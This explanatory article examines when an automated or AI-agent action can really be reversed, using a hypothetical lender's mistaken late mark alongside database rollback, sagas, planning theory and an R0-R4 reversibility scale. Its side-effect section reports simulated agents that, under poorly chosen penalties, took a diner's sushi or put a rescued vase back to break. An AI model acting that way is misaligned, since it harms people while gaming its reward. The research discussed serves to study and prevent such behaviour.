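# How to tell whether an automated action can really be undone

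## What it means to undo an automated action

Many organisations let software make changes without a person's approval. Lenders' systems flag accounts, benefits agencies' systems suspend payments, trading systems place orders, and AI agents (programs built on language models that operate other software) edit files and send messages. Organisations often allow this on the grounds that someone can reverse a mistake afterwards, a claim that people can check for each kind of action. Here, an *action* is one change that an automated system makes, such as setting a flag or deleting a file. An *undo* is any step someone takes to reverse an action, whether or not the step succeeds.

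Suppose a borrower pays a loan instalment on time, but the lender's system matches the payment to the wrong account and flags the loan as late. Nobody notices for nine days, during which four other programs at the lender read the flag. One charges the borrower a $40 late fee. Another mails a warning letter. A third adds the late mark to the monthly file for the credit bureaus, the companies that collect payment histories and sell them to other lenders. The fourth cuts the limit on the borrower's credit card with the same lender from $8,000 to $2,000. Any member of staff can reset the flag in a second, and the loan will look on screen just as it did before, but the reset doesn't reverse anything the other four programs did.

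On January 17, 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an order against American Honda Finance Corporation, a lender to Honda and Acura buyers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company had let customers defer payments and promised to keep reporting them to credit bureaus as current. It then reported them as delinquent for skipping the deferred payments. The CFPB counted about 300,000 people harmed. According to the CFPB's *American Honda Finance Corporation* (2025), the company sometimes kept sending information to the credit bureaus after determining that it was inaccurate or incomplete.

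The cut in the card limit is also realistic, and it is hard to trace. The CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* put the median reduction at about 75 percent of the credit on the affected card. It also found that credit reports do not show whether a cut resulted from the borrower's risk or the lender's internal decision-making. So another bank that sees the $2,000 limit cannot learn from the credit report that a misfiled payment caused it.

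The claim to test is that an action is reversible only if reversing it also restores the records that outside organisations hold and the behaviour of downstream processes. By that strict standard, resetting the flag does not reverse the late mark, however quickly staff can do it. A looser standard, which an "undo" button suggests, requires only that the changed field can be restored to its old value. Two people can agree on every fact about the button and still disagree about whether the action is reversible, because they are using different standards.

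### Commit and rollback

Database engineers needed terms for undoing actions long before anyone built AI agents. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a system's *state* as records and devices whose values can change. Actions read and change those values. A *transaction* is a group of actions that the system must carry out completely or not at all, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. If the system carries out all of them, the transaction *commits*, and its effects last even if the machine later fails. Otherwise the transaction *aborts*, and none of its effects survive. *Rollback* is the step that removes the effects of a half-finished transaction.

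Rollback usually depends on a log. Each time the system changes a value, it records the old value and the new one. To abort a transaction, it uses that transaction's log entries to restore the old values. Gray compared the log to the string Theseus followed back out of the Labyrinth. Following the string returned Theseus to the entrance but didn't revive the Minotaur he had killed. Rollback likewise restores the logged values but doesn't reverse the action's other effects.

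The log alone is not enough for rollback. Suppose that one transaction changes a balance, a second reads the new balance and commits, and then the first aborts. Restoring the old balance does not fix the second transaction, which has already acted on a balance that was never committed and can no longer abort. Gray's solution was to hide a transaction's changes from all other transactions until it commits, typically by locking the records. Rollback can then be perfect because no other transaction has seen the changes. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (2011), a survey by Colombo and Pace, defines rollback as leaving no evidence of the original action or of its reversal.

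Gray sorted actions into three kinds according to what an abort requires.

- *Unprotected* actions need no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is one example, and sending an intermediate message is another.
- *Protected* actions are those that the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database updates belong here.
- *Real* actions are those that nobody can undo once they have happened. Gray's examples are operations on physical devices, such as cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

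Gray also listed commitment itself among the real actions. The late mark was therefore a protected action only for the instant before the lender's database committed it. After that, in Gray's scheme, the only way to alter its effects was to run another transaction, such as the one that resets the flag. People call that reset an undo, but rollback worked because other programs had not seen the change, and by the time of the reset any of them could have read the late mark.

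For real actions, Gray prescribed delay. The system keeps a list of them and performs them only once the transaction has committed, so that a cash machine does not hand out notes for a withdrawal that then fails. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a current guide for people who build cloud software, gives similar advice. It tells designers to mark the points of no return in a workflow and to put irreversible steps after all the critical checks. Delay protects against transactions that abort, but the lender's transaction did not abort. The system committed the late mark normally and the letter went out afterwards, as it should have. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes such a transaction as committed "erroneously", because the system had no grounds for rejecting it at the time and the grounds emerged later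 from outside. The paper points out that standard recovery offers no support for undoing it.

### Compensation and the saga

After an action commits, a system can only make up for it with a further action, which Gray called a compensating transaction. Gray took the idea from contract law, where the parties to a bad deal adjust it by further dealings. For example, if an employer has underpaid someone, the remedy is another payment.

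*Restoration* is an undo after which the affected state is what it would have been without the action. *Compensation* is a further action that offsets the first and leaves a difference the parties accept, such as a refund less a fee. *Residue* is whatever still differs, after the undo, from how things would have been without the action. The baseline in each definition is the state that would have existed without the action, which can differ from the state just before it. If the borrower makes another payment during the nine days, a clerk who copies back the whole loan record from the day of the mistake will erase that payment. Microsoft likewise warns that simply restoring the original state can overwrite changes that other work has made in the meantime.

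Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, gives an inventive example of compensation, in which a company that has posted a letter to a customer telephones to ask the customer to ignore it, though the customer has still read it. Colombo and Pace observe that even when a bank reverses a transfer and charges nothing for it, the account differs from one that never had a transfer because it shows two movements of money. Enterprise Integration Patterns describes the same pair of entries and adds that the balance, which is what matters, comes out right.

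Both descriptions are correct, and they show how far the answer depends on what one agrees to look at. If the state is the balance, refunding the $40 fee restores it. If the state includes the statement, the refund leaves two extra lines. If it includes the borrower's affairs, the borrower also went up to nine days without $40, which is trivial for most people and less so for someone whose rent payment then bounced. Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that businesses often define for themselves what counts as compensation. They probably have to, since no formula says what a warning letter is worth. But the operator who wants permission to automate an action is then also the one who decides which leftovers count. In the Honda case a regulator decided. The company had to correct its earlier reports, which is an attempt at restoration, and to pay $10.3 million to customers, which is compensation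 and comes to about $34 a head if one spreads it evenly over 300,000 people. (It also paid a $2.5 million penalty.)

Gray saw that compensation gets harder when several organisations take part. In Gray's example, a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. The customer sees the trip as one transaction, but the airline has already committed its own booking as a complete transaction, so the agent cannot abort it and can only ask for a cancellation. Gray proposed that each booking should return the name and details of the transaction that would cancel it, and that the agent's system should keep these in a human-readable log. If all else failed, the compensating step might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray admitted that this might not seem very satisfying but thought it better than the manual process of the day.

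Six years later, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned compensation into a general method in *SAGAS*. Long transactions hold on to database resources and keep shorter, more common ones waiting, so they proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend what the saga has done so far.

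In *ACTA*, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) describe a saga as a series of steps, T1, T2, T3 and so on, in which every step except the last has a compensating step (CT1, CT2, CT3 and so on). Each step commits as soon as it finishes. If the saga fails after its third step, the system runs CT3, then CT2, then CT1. Colombo and Pace use an online bookshop to show why the order is reversed, because there is no sense in adding books back to the stock count if nobody has managed to unpack them. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham write that a compensating step undoes its partner "from a semantic point of view", and it need not return the database to its earlier state. In general it cannot, because other sagas can see the results of T1 and T2 before anyone knows whether T3 will work. Rollback relies on hiding such results, and sagas give up that protection to run faster.

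If the lender's chain were written as a saga, it would pair the late mark with clearing the mark, the fee with a refund, the letter with a letter of correction, and the bureau report with an amended report. It would also need a paired step to restore the card limit. The hypothetical lender has none of these pairings. Its programs each read the flag separately, no log links the fee to the mark that caused it, and the reset button clears only the late mark.

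Even a well-built saga would fit this case imperfectly, because sagas are designed to clean up after a process that stops halfway, whereas the lender's chain ran to the end but started from a mistaken belief. In the version that Chrysanthis and Ramamritham formalise, the last step has no compensating action, because once that step commits the whole saga has succeeded. Colombo and Pace similarly explain that the system usually stores a compensation when a step completes and discards it when the whole transaction succeeds. Microsoft's guidance does allow for compensation when a client asks to cancel a completed operation, but the operator then has to keep the instructions for undoing each step after everything appears to have gone well. How long the operator keeps them helps to set the *undo window*, the time during which the undo still works.

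Compensating steps can also fail. Microsoft advises designers to record how far the compensation has got, to write each step so that running it twice does no extra harm, and to alert a person when repeated attempts fail. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* still recommends compensation for keeping data consistent across separate services, such as when one program marks a loan and another charges the fee.

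### The R0 to R4 scale

Designers of AI agents have adopted the old distinctions with small changes. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which presents a system for agents that work through a graphical interface, divides actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Its examples of reversible actions are ticking a box on a form the agent has not yet submitted and clearing a draft text field. Both happen before anything like a commit, which is where Gray would have placed reversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include completing a financial settlement.

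*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) offers a finer scale. Before an action runs, the operator assigns it a *reversibility class* from R0 to R4. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each class. The examples in the last column below come from the invented lender, not the paper.

| Class | Name | What recovery involves | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act alone | Reading a loan balance |
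| R1 | Restorable | The operator can write back a recorded prior state that no outsider saw changed | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note |
| R2 | Compensable | A known step reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Charging a refundable fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access | Ask each time | Locking a borrower's online account |
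| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone | Posting a letter |

The distinction between R1 and R2 is between restoration and compensation. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever performs the undo must already have the authority to write that state back, without needing another person to step in. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They note that an audit log can meet the first condition but not the other two.

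The bureau report shows why all three are necessary. The lender has a complete copy of the file it sent, but it has no authority to edit the bureau's database and can only send a correction and wait. Meanwhile, any bank that bought a report on the borrower has seen the late mark. By contrast, the lender knows the old card limit and can restore it by itself, but it still has to find out whether the borrower's card was refused in the meantime.

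The flag itself could arguably be classed at either end of the scale. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by the most serious effect that applies, and they count deliberately delivering content to outsiders as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Setting the flag is therefore R4 if the letter and the bureau report are part of the action. But Waghmare and Sufi classify a change that merely triggers a notification along the way by how recoverable the change itself is, and on that reading the flag could be R1. They concede that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. For a lender whose warning letters go out automatically, the classification depends mostly on where that boundary lies.

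Their condition about observers is in one way looser than the claim under test, because it covers only outside parties, and the programs that charged the fee and cut the limit belong to the lender. If the chain had stopped at the fee, before the borrower saw a statement, no outsider would have noticed anything and the lender could have reset the flag on its own authority, but the $40 would still be missing from the borrower's account. Requiring a full record of the prior state to include the fee ledger as well as the flag would close this gap, but only if somebody knew in advance that the fee program read the flag.

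The classes describe how reversible an action is, not how much harm it does. Waghmare and Sufi separate the two because an action that someone can compensate for can still hurt people before the compensation arrives. Each class describes what follows when a command succeeds as requested, so the classes do not cover malfunctions. The lender's case was not a malfunction, because the command to mark the loan succeeded.

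The label determines whether a system may act without a person's approval. By default, the software that Waghmare and Sufi released with the scale requires approval for any action in R2, R3 or R4, and leaves existing permissions in force for R0 and R1. It treats any action it does not recognise as R4. Their draft catalogue of 536 tools that AI agents can call puts 333 in R0, 31 in R1 and 115 in R4, so only a small minority of the tools that change anything are restorable. These labels are draft judgements, not measurements. An overly cautious label has very different consequences from an overly permissive one. If the lender labels the late mark R4 when it should be R1, a clerk spends time approving routine changes. If the lender labels it R1 when it should be R4, the system marks the loan and then notifies someone, who may not read the notification until the letter is already in the post.

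## Deciding what counts as full reversal

A promise to return a record to its "prior state" is ambiguous. It can mean the state just before the action or, as in the definition of restoration above, the state that would exist today if the action had never happened. The two differ when something else has changed since the action, such as the borrower making another payment.

Lawyers face the same ambiguity. A country that breaks international law owes restitution to the country it injured. In a commentary on draft rules for such cases, the United Nations International Law Commission wrote that restitution "is not uniformly defined". It can mean re-establishing the situation that existed before the act, or creating the situation that would exist if the act had never been committed. The French text of the commentary explains that the second, wider definition also covers losses from the intervening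 period. The Commission chose the narrower definition, as did the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). This does little harm in law, because the injured country can claim compensation for the remaining losses. Undoing an automated action provides no such compensation, so an assessor who adopts the narrow definition leaves out the nine days.

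### Sound compensation

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz worked out what the wider definition requires of a database. Take a transaction T that has written some values. They call T *externalized* once another transaction reads those values. The transactions that do so are T's dependents, and the set of them is dep(T). A transaction belongs to dep(T) only if the value it read was still T's. If a clerk had corrected the late flag before the letter program read it, the letter would not depend on the late mark. (Finding the dependents in a real organisation is a separate job.)

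Suppose someone wants to undo T with a compensating transaction, CT, while keeping the work of the transactions that depend on T. If T has no dependents, CT must have the same effect as simply undoing T. If it has some, Korth and colleagues point out that the log left after deleting only T's operations may not be valid, because the dependents acted on values that no longer exist. They therefore compare the real history with a hypothetical one in which the dependents run alone.

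In the paper's notation, a history is a sequence of operations that turns a starting state into a final one. Let S be the state before T ran, X the real history of T, its dependents and CT, and Y some history of the dependents alone. The compensation is *sound* if X(S) = Y(S), meaning the database ends up as it would have if the dependents had run from S without T or CT. Getting Y requires running the dependents' programs again, and they may behave differently when they read different data.

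For example, a clerk mistakenly deposits 100 into a bank account that holds 50. A payment program then receives a request for 120, checks that the balance covers it, and pays, which leaves 30. When the bank discovers the mistake and removes the deposit, the balance falls to -70. Without the mistake, the program would have refused the payment and the balance would be 50. If the request had instead been a withdrawal of 30, which the bank would have allowed either way, removing the deposit would have left 20, the same balance as if the mistake had never happened.

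| | Payment of 120 | Withdrawal of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 50 | 50 |
| After the mistaken deposit | 150 | 150 |
| After the payment or withdrawal | 30 | 120 |
| After removing the deposit | -70 | 20 |
| If the deposit had never happened | 50 | 20 |

The bank performed the same undo in both columns, but it was sound only for the withdrawal. Whether removing the deposit counts as a full reversal therefore depends on what happened between the deposit and its removal.

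The bank could also write the old figure of 50 back into the account. The balance would then be what it would have been without the mistake, but the payee would still have the 120, and the bank would have paid for it. The figure of -70 at least accurately shows that the customer spent 70 more than they had. To reach the state that would have existed without the mistake, the bank has to get the 120 back from the payee, whose account may be at another bank.

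An assessor can sometimes tell that compensation will be sound without running the hypothetical history. Two operations *commute* if doing them in either order gives the same result. Korth and colleagues prove that compensation is sound if every operation of the dependents commutes with every operation of CT, because one can then move CT's operations back through the history until they directly follow T's and cancel them. In their example, T adds 2 to a number, a dependent adds some other amount, and CT subtracts 2. If the number starts at 10 and the dependent adds 5, it goes from 10 to 12 to 17 to 15, which is also the result of the dependent adding 5 to 10 without T or CT.

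Removing a mistaken deposit doesn't fully reverse it if a program has multiplied the balance in the meantime. Suppose an account holds 50 plus a mistaken deposit of 100, and a program credits 1 percent interest. The balance goes from 150 to 151.50, and removing the deposit leaves 51.50. Interest on the true balance would have left 50.50, so the customer keeps an extra 1.00.

The payment of 120 fails because the payment program read the balance before it paid. Subtracting 120 and subtracting 100 commute, since the result is -70 in either order. But reading is also an operation in the model, and it does not commute with removing the deposit, because the program would read 150 before the removal and 50 after it. The withdrawal program also read the balance, so the theorem does not guarantee that result either. The result was sound only because 150 and 50 are both more than 30. An assessor can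 therefore clear dependents that only add and subtract, but has to work through any that make a decision.

Korth and colleagues accept some compensations that are not sound. They describe a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and a counter showing 10 rejected requests. One customer reserves the last 5 seats. A request for 3 seats then fails, and the counter goes to 11. When the first customer cancels, the database shows 95 reservations and 11 rejections. Without the first customer's reservation, the request for 3 seats would have succeeded, and the database would have shown 98 reservations and 10 rejections. The compensation is therefore not sound, but they call it "intuitively acceptable". That seems right for the airline, which has a consistent database and five seats to sell, but the three people who were refused seats might disagree.

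To allow for such cases, the paper defines weaker forms of soundness, in which the real outcome only needs to share some desirable property with the hypothetical one. For the flight, that property could be that reservations never exceed seats, which holds in both outcomes. The bank account fails even this test if the property is that the balance never goes below zero, because only the hypothetical outcome has it.

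The definition has gaps that matter outside databases. It leaves out what Gray calls real actions, such as dispensing cash, so it does not apply to the lender's warning letter. Sometimes no hypothetical history exists because the dependents could not have run without T, as with a payment into an account that a clerk opened by mistake. Korth and colleagues stipulate that compensation is never sound in such cases. They also concede that many transactions in practical systems do not meet the conditions of their theorems for the weaker forms. They suggest that only transactions that meet those conditions be allowed to see unfinished work.

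By this definition, though, resetting the flag clearly does not fully reverse the late mark, because the fee, the reduced card limit and the late mark in the bureau file all remain. If the lender's four programs had run without the mark, they would have found nothing to act on, and the borrower's card limit would still be $8,000.

### Undoing the consequences first

Korth and colleagues try to keep the dependents' work, but a different tradition requires the operator to undo it. In *Reversible Communicating Systems* (2004), Danos and Krivine devised a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side, exchange messages and can backtrack. In their system, a program can take back a step if and only if doing so leads to a causally equivalent past. According to *Enabling Replications and Contexts in Reversible Concurrent Calculus* (2021), two histories are causally equivalent if you can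 turn one into the other by swapping neighbouring steps that are independent of each other, and by deleting any step and its reversal when the reversal immediately follows.

The resulting rule, *causal-consistent reversibility*, is that one can undo any action provided that one has already undone all the actions that depend on it (*A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages*, 2016). *Transition Systems from Causal Reversible Bundle Event Structures* (2026) recommends this rule for systems that have to return to a consistent past state after an error. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (2026) proves for its own system that dependencies are the only thing that can block an undo.

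In the bank example, the rule requires the bank to recover the payment first, which returns the balance from 30 to 150, and then remove the deposit, which returns it to 50. The account passes only through balances it has already had. Removing the deposit first produces -70, a balance that the payment program would never have allowed. According to *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021), undoing actions out of causal order can, in general, lead to states that no forward run could reach, and long-running transactions sometimes need this kind of undoing. A bank that accepts the overdraft and bills the customer for 70 is choosing to undo actions out of causal order.

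Causal consistency is stricter than soundness in one respect. The withdrawal of 30 depended on the deposit, because the program read a balance that included it. Causal consistency therefore requires the bank to reverse the withdrawal, remove the deposit and then perform the withdrawal again. The customer would have to hand back 30 in cash and then receive it again. Under soundness, the bank can leave the withdrawal alone. This suggests using soundness to judge the result, and causal order as a safe procedure when nobody can work out what the dependent actions would have done without the action being undone.

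Anyone applying the rule to an organisation also has to check that every step has a reversal, because the proofs take this as an axiom. In the lender's case it fails, since a posted letter can't be reversed. The lender can't undo the flag, or any other step before the letter, until it has undone the letter. By this standard, a single irreversible consequence makes the original action irreversible too, even if someone can easily reset the field. Colombo and Pace describe a related difficulty, which they call an interaction commitment. Once two processes with no common recovery point have interacted, restoring each from its own saved copy may leave them inconsistent with each other.

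### Whether a way back exists at all

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, have studied whether an action can be undone at all. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa, Faber et al., 2020) sets out a general framework in which an action is reversible in a given state if some sequence of the available actions leads from the result back to that state. The sequence need not include an action labelled "undo".

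This definition ties reversibility to the state in which the action happens, so the same action can be reversible at one time and irreversible at another. The framework also calls an action *uniformly* reversible if one fixed way of undoing it works in every state, rather than a different way being needed for different states. A fixed undo button needs uniform reversibility. Suppose one customer has a credit limit of $8,000 and another has $5,000, and the lender's program sets both to $2,000. The two cards now look the same, so no fixed instruction can restore both limits.

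*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about when a single plan can reverse an action in every case. Such a plan exists if and only if the action and some plan that reverses it both involve only facts that the action's preconditions fix. "Set the limit to $2,000" fails this test because it does not specify the old limit. "Change the limit from $8,000 to $2,000" passes, assuming the lender has an action for changing it back. A designer can therefore make some actions easier to reverse by requiring each command to include the value it replaces.

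No fast general method for checking reversibility is known. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier result that the problem is PSPACE-complete when each action has only one possible outcome. That makes it as hard as planning, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The paper also covers actions with several possible outcomes, which are *weakly* reversible if there is some chance of getting back after each outcome and *strongly* reversible if some policy guarantees getting back. It proves that checking weak reversibility is also PSPACE-complete and that checking strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so any method for the strong version must sometimes take exponential time. In the 2026 paper, where rules apply to whole kinds of object, the most general form of the question is undecidable, so no program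 can answer it in every case.

These results are about the worst case for finding a way to undo an action. Checking a proposed undo from a particular state is much easier, and an assessor will usually have one to check. But all the results depend on having a complete list of the available actions and what each one changes. The lender would have needed to list the fee program before any of this could help.

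Knowing that an action can always be reversed doesn't tell you how much reversing it will cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that shops online. Putting an item in the basket always costs 1 to reverse. Reversing an order means getting the same item back in the basket. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item again and puts it back in the basket, for a total cost of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which costs 10 and brings the total to 12.

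Even the figure of 12 assumes that the item stays available while the agent tries to put it back. If it doesn't, the agent has to search again. If the attempts eventually succeed, the order is strongly reversible, but no fixed limit on effort covers the worst case, because nobody knows how many attempts it will take. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action that can't be undone with acceptable effort in the worst case. An operator who reports only the easiest way to undo an action shows very little about how hard undoing it could be.

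### Choosing the baseline

In the basic planning model, nothing changes unless the planner acts, so returning to the earlier state is the same as reaching the state that would have existed without the action. When things can change on their own, someone has to choose which of the two counts as full reversal. Research on training AI agents to avoid side effects provides the clearest evidence that this choice matters. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) rewarded simulated agents for doing a task and penalized them for changing their surroundings. The penalty measured how far the current state was from a *baseline* state, and they tried several baselines.

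If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gets a penalty for any change, including changes other people make. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner while the agent has to walk to a goal square. Under two of the three penalties tested with this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, so the diner could not eat it. The clerk who copies back an old loan record and erases the borrower's later payment makes the same mistake.

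Krakovna and colleagues also tried an *inaction* baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agents then left the sushi alone. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. Agents that interfered with the sushi or put the vase back scored 0, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi task and 0.98 on the vase task.

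The remedy was a *stepwise* baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removed both behaviours. It also comes closest to what an assessor needs to know about the late mark, which is what would have happened without it. The plain inaction baseline would be a world in which the lender's software had never run and nobody had recorded the borrower's earlier instalments.

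The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline for the next action, so the agent gets no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what happens with and without the action and compare the results over time. In their version, the agent does nothing during the simulation. For the lender, the other programs have to keep running as normal, because they produce the letter and the bureau file.

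They also measured distance from the baseline in a way that captures scale. A simple yes-or-no measure gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, takes every possible state and asks how much harder it has become to get there:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) - R(current, x), 0)

Here R is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If there are four states, and the agent could have reached all of them with certainty but can now reach only three, then d is 0.25. The same idea applies to the borrower, since a cut in the card limit prevents purchases that the borrower could still make after a $40 fee. However, calculating this exactly is feasible only in very small simulated worlds.

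"Doing nothing" also needs a definition, because an assessor has to say what takes the action's place as well as what to remove. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing, so almost anything else the agent does looks harmless by comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point about any task that needs continuous control. The lender has a milder version of the problem. If its software had not set the late mark, the payment would still be in the wrong account, and the next night's run would presumably have set the mark. The useful comparison is with a world in which the software matched the payment correctly.

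Getting closer to the baseline is not always an improvement, either. *Low impact agency* (2023) observes that an agent aiming for the inaction baseline would reverse its actions regardless of the harm this might do. Suppose that a clerk opened the borrower's file because of the late mark, noticed that someone else was applying for a loan in the borrower's name, and stopped it. Strict restoration would let the fraud go ahead. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should reverse what it did only as a means to its task, such as opening a door on the way out, and keep the results the task was meant to achieve. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) concedes that the stepwise baseline cannot separate the two, because it removes the incentive for every kind of reversal. A person still has to decide which consequences are worth keeping.

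### What an assessor has to write down

Whether the lender's reset counts as full reversal depends on five choices. It counts under the options in the middle column below, but not under those in the right-hand column.

| Choice | Loose answer | Strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which state | The late flag | The flag, the fee, the card limit, the letter and the bureau's file |
| Which baseline | The flag just before the mark | Everything as it would stand today had the software matched the payment correctly |
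| Whose viewpoint | A clerk looking at the loan screen | The borrower, and any bank that buys a credit report |
| What time horizon | The moment of the reset | After the next bureau file and card statement |
| What residue is acceptable | Anything that the screen does not show | Log entries, and a charge and refund that cancel out |

Anyone who claims an action was fully reversed has to say for whom, and this is the easiest part of the claim to leave out. Korth and colleagues describe a customer who returns goods to a shop. The original sale may have caused the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it cancels that order and whether it refunds the customer in cash or store credit. A refund may settle the matter for the customer but still leave the supplier with a cancelled order.

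The time horizon should run at least until the slowest known dependent has acted. For the lender that is the monthly bureau file, so a check on the day of the reset would come too early. But the longer the horizon, the more unrelated events affect the comparison.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to write down how much residue is acceptable. Its system checks an AI agent's planned actions against a hand-written list of which tools reverse which. Where a reversal only compensates for the action, the person who writes the list names the kind of loss, such as a cancellation fee or an entry in an audit trail, and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The system scores a sequence of undo steps by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. If the person has full confidence in an entry, a loss weighted 0.1 gives a score of 0.9 and passes, while a loss weighted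 0.3 gives 0.7 and is blocked. Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis that may fail. The weights are human judgements, but anyone can read the list and dispute it before the agent acts.

Strict restoration makes every action irreversible if the state includes everything. After a reset, time has passed, the log is longer, and a clerk has spent a minute on the work. Even under the planning definition, no action would be reversible if the state included a clock.

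However, the point about time only works against the narrower definition, which requires restoring the state before the action. The other definition compares today with what today would have been if the borrower's loan had never received a late mark, and nine days would have passed in either case.

Log entries are different because they would not exist without the action, but people usually want to keep them. *Reversible Communicating Processes* (2016) contrasts recovery systems, which must behave as if no error had ever occurred, with programs that backtrack and use information from the abandoned path. The lender needs a record of the mistake to find and correct the copies. A reasonable test is whether the entry will cause any person or process to treat the borrower differently. It passes if only an auditor reads it, but fails if a scoring program counts corrected late marks against borrowers.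 Korth and colleagues allow something similar when they define soundness for a chosen set of data items instead of the whole database.

A harder version of the objection is that small changes spread. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a different future, down to the weather. Nobody can know what this borrower would have done in those nine days with a clean record. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring side effects, handles this by running each environment many times with and without the agent's actions and comparing the two distributions of outcomes. A lender could do something similar, though less cleanly, by comparing many borrowers whom it wrongly marked late with similar borrowers whom it didn't. This would show a general effect on, say, loan applications, but not how the error affected any one borrower.

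Some harmful residue will not be worth removing. Under the UN's draft articles, a state need not make restitution if doing so is materially impossible, or if the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Any compensation it pays instead still doesn't count as restitution. Similarly, the lender may decide that a letter of correction is good enough. It should then record the original letter as accepted residue, preferably before it automates the late mark, and describe the mark as compensated rather than reversed.

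## Tracing everything the action affected

Judging whether an undo is sound, or undoing consequences before their causes, requires knowing what the consequences were. An assessor can find them by drawing an *effect graph*, a diagram whose points are the records, processes and people that an action changed, and whose arrows show which change led to which. The set dep(T) in the previous section covers only the direct readers of a change, whereas an effect graph also includes whatever read those readers' output, and so on.

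### Building the graph

The assessor works from logs if the action has already happened. To assess an action that a system may take in the future, the assessor applies the same steps to everything that could read the change. A past case of the same action is a good place to start.

1. List every write. The database's own log is the best source, since a program's documentation may leave out minor writes such as an entry in a history table.
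2. List what has read each write, including readers that then changed nothing. A program that reads a late mark and leaves the customer off a list of loan offers has acted on the mark too.
3. Add the jobs and messages that the write set off, such as overnight copies, alerts and emails.
4. Treat each change that turns up as a new write and repeat the search. Continue until every arrow ends or reaches the *system boundary*, the line between what the operator can inspect and rewrite and what it cannot.
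5. Mark each point as restorable, compensable, lost or unknown. "Lost" means that no available step can restore the point or acceptably offset it. "Unknown" means that nobody has found out.
6. Work out the order of undo by following the arrows backwards.

### The lender's graph

The table shows the graph for the late mark. Each row is a point, and the third column lists the points with arrows leading to it.

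| No. | Point | Follows from | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late flag on the loan | The mismatched payment | Restorable |
| 2 | $40 late fee | 1 | Compensable, by a refund |
| 3 | Warning letter | 1 | Lost, though the lender can send a correction |
| 4 | Late mark in the monthly file for the credit bureaus | 1 | Compensable, by an amended file |
| 5 | Card limit of $2,000 | 1 | Restorable |
| 6 | Any card purchases refused since the cut | 5 | Lost |
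| 7 | The bureaus' own records | 4 and 5 | Unknown |
| 8 | Decisions by banks that bought a credit report | 7 | Unknown |
| 9 | What the borrower did about the fee, the letter and the refusals | 2, 3 and 6 | Unknown |

Resetting the flag clears point 1 but leaves the other eight untouched. It also leaves the payment in the wrong account. That mistake caused the flag, so it isn't one of the flag's effects, but an assessor should still check the flag's immediate cause, because the flag can be set again if the cause isn't corrected.

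Two arrows lead to point 7, because the bureaus receive the late mark in the loan's entry and the lower limit in the card's entry. If the lender cut the limit after this month's file went out, the $2,000 figure will reach the bureaus next month, well after the reset. Effects that haven't happened yet belong in the graph too, and they are the easiest to prevent.

The lender undoes the effects in reverse order, starting with those furthest from the flag. Someone first has to stop the four programs from acting on this loan, or the fee program might charge again while the flag is still set. The lender then sends the bureaus an amended file, refunds the fee, mails a letter of correction, moves the payment and clears the flag last. The card limit is an exception to this order, because the lender has to restore the $8,000 limit before it can truthfully report it.

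Clearing the flag last helps because the loan still looks unfinished to anyone who opens it in the meantime. Since points 3 and 6 are lost, the lender has to record the letter and the refusals as residue before it clears the flag.

### Dependency chains

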